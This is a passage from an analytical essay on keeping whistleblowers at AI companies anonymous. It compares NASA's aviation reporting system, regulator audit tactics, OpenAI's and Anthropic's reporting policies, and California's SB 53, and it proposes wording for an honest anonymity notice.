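This order solves most of the follow-up problem because the analyst can ask anything, including questions whose answers would identify the reporter, before anyone outside sees the report. He can also ask her who else was present, then leave out whatever points to her. NASA's *ASRS*, an account of the system's first 25 years, says identities remain "confidential, and ultimately, anonymous". Once NASA has returned the strip, anyone who hacks into its systems or subpoenas its records will find no name.

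The reporter keeps the strip as proof that she reported. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, will waive the penalty for many accidental violations if the person shows that she filed a report within ten days. NASA doesn't need to keep her name for this, since she can show the FAA the strip herself.

The drawback is that she has to trust NASA until it returns the strip. The FAA realised that aviation staff wouldn't give their names to an agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA, which has no enforcement role, to run the system. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes this as a buffer between those who report safety lapses and those who police aviation. The trust seems to have lasted, as the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has had over 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, NASA's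 *CALLBACK*.

An AI company could not easily provide the same assurance if it ran such a system itself. According to NASA's account, organisations with internal systems may be tempted to suppress information that makes them look bad, and worries about legal liability can distort their investigations.

Even an independent scheme modelled on NASA's might not suit the engineer. The company would still have eight suspects, and the scheme might not protect her identity. NASA's scheme deals mainly with hazards and honest mistakes, and excludes accidents and crimes. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older edition of its rules, states that NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes without removing identifying details. The engineer is accusing a director of deliberately leaving out a result, which may be illegal, so before giving her name she would need to know whether the scheme would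 pass on her report in the same way.

The analyst also has to think of every question before returning the strip. If he notices a gap in the report a month later, he won't know whom to call.

### Getting the evidence from someone else

British police often have to investigate without asking the reporter anything. Crimestoppers, a UK charity, passes them more than 100,000 reports a year without saying who made them. In *The Future of Crime Reporting*, Cole and Stickings give the example of a tip that names a handbag thief and the time and place of the theft. The police watch the CCTV recording, see a distinctive jacket, and find the jacket and the handbag at the suspect's home. The tip isn't evidence in court, but it shows the police where to look.

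The regulator could use the engineer's report in the same way. Before approaching the company, it should ask her roughly how many people know each fact she reported. It doesn't need their names. Her estimates would help the regulator decide how to use each fact.

| Fact | People who know it | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests its models for dangerous capabilities | Anyone at the company | Mention it freely |
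| Its safety report leaves out the network-intrusion result | The eight | Request the records of all the tests, without singling this one out |
| A director wrote "not for publication" on the draft | Four of the eight | Say nothing about the comment until the company hands over the draft |

The regulator could request the results from every team that tests the model and all drafts of the safety report from the communications team, without mentioning the director's comment. The comment would then reach the regulator in the company's own files.

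Making this request as part of a routine audit would be better still, because the company might not realise that anyone had reported it. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will report it in a given year, and the regulator audits every company that is reported. If the regulator audits no others, the company can infer from an audit that somebody reported it, and the chance that it was the engineer is 46 per cent. If the regulator also audits a quarter of the other companies at random, the chance that anyone reported this company falls to 31 per cent, and the chance that the engineer did falls to 14 per cent. If it audits every company every year, the company learns nothing from being audited, and the chance that the engineer reported it is about 5 per cent.

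For this to work, the audit has to look routine. If auditors usually come in March and spend a day on each test, the company will suspect that someone made a report when they arrive in June and spend a week on network intrusion.

The regulator can also interview everyone in the group, asking the same questions in the same order and spending about the same time with each person. Ideally, the interviewer wouldn't know which of them had reported. He should ask what happened to the test result but never who contacted the regulator, because that question would force the engineer to lie, confess or refuse to answer. If each of the other seven has a 20 per cent chance of confirming the omission when asked directly, the chance that at least one does is 79 per cent. The regulator would then have a source who spoke in an official interview. Interviewing only the eight would show the company that the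 regulator already knew who was aware of the result, so the regulator should also interview others who worked on the model's release.

If an investigator still wants to ask the engineer how she knows something, he should consider whether he needs the answer. Stubben, Burris and colleagues, in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, analysed over two million internal reports at listed US companies. Managers were more likely to find a report credible and act on it if the reporter had heard about the problem from others than if she had experienced it herself. The two kinds of report may have concerned different matters, but the result suggests a report can be useful even if it doesn't claim first-hand knowledge. The engineer could therefore leave out how she learned of the omission, though she shouldn't pretend somebody told her.

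These methods also make the process fairer to the director. Once the regulator has the draft from the company's files, it can show him his comment and ask him to explain it, and he can answer without seeing the engineer's report. If he gave the instruction aloud and nobody wrote it down, the regulator would have to rely on what people remembered. If none of the engineer's colleagues confirmed the instruction, the regulator might have to ask her to testify under her own name.

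## What do AI companies' own channels promise, and what could they promise honestly?

The engineer could also report inside the company without giving her name. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept anonymous reports from staff, and a California law requires large AI developers to do so. But an internal report goes straight to the employer, with no regulator or lawyer to reword it first.

### The published policies

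In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower policy, which covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its rules for managing the risks of its models. OpenAI issued a much longer version of its own policy on 12 January 2026. The table uses the policy text from OpenAI (2026) and, for Anthropic, the summary in AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

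| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Are anonymous reports accepted? | Yes, in writing or by voice, through its Integrity Line | Yes, through software from NAVEX |
| Who is in charge? | The Compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who reads the reports? | Compliance and "relevant subject matter experts"; for misconduct, often HR, lawyers or Security | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or Anthropic's president if the report is about that officer |
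| Is trying to identify a reporter forbidden? | Not explicitly | AIWI mentions no ban |
| What are the exceptions to confidentiality? | Sharing with people who need to know; legally required disclosure in the EU and the United Arab Emirates; identity checks for some harassment reports in Korea | AIWI mentions none |

OpenAI tells staff who use the line anonymously that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". This is better than a promise of discretion, because nobody at OpenAI can leak or hand over metadata they can't access. But it covers only the line itself, and if the engineer opens the line on her work laptop, the laptop may record the visit. One of the policy's links also appears to be an internal company shortcut, and OpenAI's own systems could log her click on it.

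The policy forbids retaliation, including adverse action intended to discourage people from raising concerns. Like the EU directive's, this ban probably wouldn't apply to someone who quietly checked who had opened a file.

Some staff may also handle both misconduct reports and leaks. OpenAI's security team is one of those that can lead a misconduct investigation, and its staff reportedly use a custom version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. Under the policy, the misconduct that staff should report includes media leaks and the use of unapproved communication channels. The security team could therefore receive the engineer's allegation and later a colleague's suspicion that she had talked to a journalist. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a report, but the policy has no rule that separates misconduct investigations from leak investigations.

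OpenAI's policy recommends that staff raise AI safety concerns through normal business channels first, because people often need a lot of context to judge them. This is sensible advice for solving the problem, but staff who follow it will often have identified themselves before they use the anonymous line. If the engineer objected openly first, she would be the leading suspect when an anonymous report followed.

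Anthropic's anonymous channel might not cover her report. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the channel as specifically for potential violations of the company's RSP commitments. If leaving out a test result broke no such commitment, she would have to rely on Anthropic's other policies, which the company hadn't published when AIWI wrote its summary.

Staff at other companies had even less information. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies by late January 2026. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a non-public policy that applied only to its own employees. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered questions about publishing their policies.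 One AI company, which AIWI's founder wouldn't name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish their policies.

An unpublished policy hinders anonymity as well as public scrutiny. *Call on AI Companies*, the post that launched AIWI's campaign in 2025, quotes an insider who knew little about their company's procedures and found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Asking HR how to report anonymously gives the company a clue to who the reporter is. An employee can read a published policy at home without anyone knowing.

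### AIWI's criticisms and OpenAI's reply

AIWI, the non-profit that runs the Third Opinion service, reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. By AIWI's count, the 2026 version wholly or partly addresses eight of them. The new policy makes safety concerns a separate category, gives Compliance a central role and commits OpenAI to acknowledging reports of misconduct within two business days. OpenAI replied that it had started the revision before it received AIWI's comments, so AIWI can't take credit for all of these changes.

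Several of the remaining criticisms matter for anonymity:

- Only the EU appendix requires the reporter's consent before OpenAI shares information that could identify them. Staff elsewhere, including in California, have no such promise.
- It isn't clear how independent Compliance is from the legal team, HR and senior executives.
- The policy describes no way to appeal, and no regular reports on how well the system works.
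- A promise in a policy may not be legally enforceable, particularly in the United States, where most employment contracts let the company dismiss staff at will.

AIWI advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern internally. One reason is that the US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation protects only people who report to the SEC. If the engineer reported only inside the company, they would have to rely on other laws, such as California's.

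AIWI also cites figures suggesting that internal reporting is dangerous, but they are hard to interpret. It says that 95 per cent of retaliation cases involve people who first reported internally. But most whistleblowers report internally first, so they would make up most of the cases even if doing so were no riskier. If three quarters of whistleblowers report internally first, as AIWI's figure for successful SEC cases suggests, the 95 per cent implies that they face about six times the risk of those who go straight outside. If the share is 84 per cent, the SEC's other figure, and they make up "over 90 per cent" of retaliation cases, as AIWI says elsewhere, their risk is less than twice as high. The figures also come from different groups of people, and many of the internal reporters presumably gave their names, so neither estimate is a good guide to the risk of using an anonymous line.

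### What California requires

SB 53, the state's AI safety law, makes an anonymous internal channel compulsory for the largest developers. As AIWI describes the law, those developers also have to do the following:

- send the reporter monthly updates during an investigation
- report on whistleblowing to officers and directors every quarter
- notify employees of their rights every year
- have a separate procedure for allegations against senior leaders

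AIWI found that OpenAI's policy provides the channel but doesn't commit the company to these four duties. OpenAI may carry them out anyway, since it can comply with a law without describing how in its policy.

The monthly updates should help an anonymous reporter. If she knows when to expect news, she can visit the message box once a month instead of every few days, which leaves fewer traces. The quarterly reports are riskier for her because they tell more senior people what somebody alleged, and one of them may remember who objected. A company could reduce this risk by giving the board a full account of the problem without the reporter's wording or the date of the report.

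Who may use the channel also affects anonymity. SB 53's special protections cover only staff responsible for managing critical safety risks. If a company let only those staff use its anonymous line, anyone who read a report would know that one of them wrote it. OpenAI's policy has no such restriction, which AIWI praises. Opening the line to everyone takes little effort and avoids giving away this clue.

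### Would a federal law displace it?

By early December 2026 Congress hadn't passed a law that overrides SB 53. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but a challenge would weaken SB 53 only if it succeeded in court.

The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 after releasing a wider draft in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Anonymous channels aren't on that list, so SB 53's requirement for one would probably survive. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may make the omission illegal, looks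 more vulnerable because it concerns transparency. But a court might decide that a rule already in force isn't "new".

Trahan is now rewriting the clause. According to a summary she released on 19 November, state laws more protective than the bill would stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she hasn't released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

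Anthropic has circulated its own draft of a federal bill. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says it would bar states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans and tests, and so undo most of California's law. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

### Keeping the promise and still exposing the reporter

Suppose the engineer works for a company with a policy like OpenAI's and reports the missing test result as carefully as she can:

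1. She opens the line on her own computer, away from home and work. Compliance receives the allegation without her name, and can't see where it came from.
2. Nobody in Compliance knows enough about network intrusion to judge whether the company should have published the result, so they consult an expert.
3. The people who know most about the test are the eight who knew about the omission. Compliance describes the allegation to one of them.
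4. He knows he didn't write the report, and he remembers that the engineer objected. On the same assumptions as before, he puts the chance that she wrote it at 50 per cent.

Compliance has kept every promise, since it looked at no metadata, disclosed no name and told only someone who arguably needed to know. The reporter could also be exposed without her report changing anything. The review of an AI safety concern isn't a formal investigation, and Compliance may close the matter if it concludes that the right people made the decision with enough information.

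Anthropic's arrangement might avoid the third step, because a Responsible Scaling Officer should understand a technical allegation without help. But he is more likely than a compliance officer to know the team and to have heard who objected. A company could instead keep on call one or two outside experts who could judge the allegation and wouldn't know the eight.

Asking the reporter whom to avoid can help identify them. If the engineer tells Compliance not to talk to two named colleagues, she has probably revealed that neither wrote the report. She could instead ask Compliance not to consult anyone on the project, a request any of the eight might make.

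### What an honest notice would separate

"Your report is anonymous" combines several promises, and a company can keep only some of them. The table shows how far OpenAI's policy covers each promise.

| What a reporter needs to know | What OpenAI's policy offers | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| What the company won't record | It can't access the line's metadata | Whether a supplier keeps any, and what work devices record |
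| Whom it will tell | A limited number of people who need to know | Whether they include the reporter's own team |
| What it may have to disclose | Exceptions for the EU and the United Arab Emirates | What happens if a US court demands the report |
| What others may infer | Nothing | How likely colleagues are to guess |

If an outside supplier runs a company's reporting line and keeps connection records for a month, the company can truthfully say that it has no access to them, but a court could still order the supplier to hand them over. A supplier that deletes the records straight away would have none to hand over.

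The fourth needs a warning, because no company can promise that colleagues won't guess. A short notice for an AI company could read as follows:

> **Before you report**
>
> If you don't give your name, this line won't record your name, internet address or device. Your work laptop, phone and network keep their own records, so it is safer to use your own device away from the office. Two people in Compliance will read your report, and we will ask you before we show your words to anyone else. Nobody here may try to find out who you are, and we may dismiss anyone who tries. A court or government agency could order us to hand over your report and our messages to you. If the law allows, we will tell you first. We can't stop people from guessing who you are, because we have to ask questions to look into your report and your colleagues may recognise the facts. If fewer than 20 people know what you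 are reporting, or you have already raised it openly, it is safest to assume that someone will suspect you. We won't confirm or deny any guess. You can ask how we would investigate before you tell us any details. You can also go to a lawyer or a government agency without telling us.

The number 20 is a judgement. With 20 people and no other evidence, each has a 5 per cent chance of being the reporter. If one of them has objected openly, her chance rises to 24 per cent. A company might reasonably choose 10 or 50, but any number lets the reader check her own situation against it, which she can't do with "we may be unable to guarantee anonymity".

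Compliance must refuse to confirm or deny any guess about who the reporter is, including wrong ones. If it denied each wrong guess and stayed silent about the right one, a manager could find the reporter by naming eight people in turn. But this also means Compliance can't clear a colleague who is wrongly suspected.

The ban on looking for the reporter is the hardest promise to keep, because investigators still have to ask who knew about the test. The company could at least forbid them to ask who used the line or to search for traces of its use. It could also keep the report away from anyone working on a leak inquiry. An outside auditor could check compliance afterwards if the security team's searches leave a record. To make the ban enforceable, the company would probably have to put it in employment contracts as well as the policy.

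A large developer in California could send this notice with the yearly one about employees' rights. Everyone would then receive it, and nobody would have to look it up just before reporting.

### Would the warning scare people off?

A notice like this will probably stop some people from reporting, especially those who know something few others know. The engineer has to take the paragraph about guessing seriously, whereas someone reporting expenses fraud that 60 colleagues could have noticed can ignore it.

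Warning reporters that colleagues might guess who they are can deter some of them, but so can a broken promise of anonymity. Suppose a company receives 50 anonymous reports a year, and the warning would deter five of them. Without the warning, a reporter who believed she was safe might be exposed, and the news might cut reports by 40 per cent for two years, a loss of 40 reports. On these made-up figures, the warning saves more reports than it loses if it prevents more than one such drop every eight years. The warning can't stop colleagues from guessing, but a reporter who knew the risk has less reason to feel that the company misled her, and so do the people who hear about her exposure.

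If the warning deters the engineer from reporting to the company, they might go to a regulator instead. That would be a loss for the company but perhaps not for the public.

Staff may also learn little from the warning that they don't already suspect. An insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies* expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". People who talk to a whistleblowing campaign are probably more distrustful than their colleagues, so most staff may not share this view. But OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 probably didn't make anyone there more trusting, whatever the reasons for it. Staff who already doubt the company may find a promise more believable if its limits are stated.

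Even if the warning did reduce the number of reports, leaving it out would be hard to justify. The company would be getting information from the engineer by letting her misjudge a risk to her career, and she is the one whose career would suffer if she guessed wrong.

One company could hardly measure the size of the effect alone. With 50 reports a year, the total varies by about seven by chance, which would hide a drop of five. Several companies could introduce the notice at different times and pool their figures. AIWI already asks companies to publish the number of reports, complaints of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. They could also publish how many anonymous reporters believed that someone had identified them, as a company-wide total so that the figure couldn't be traced to a small team.
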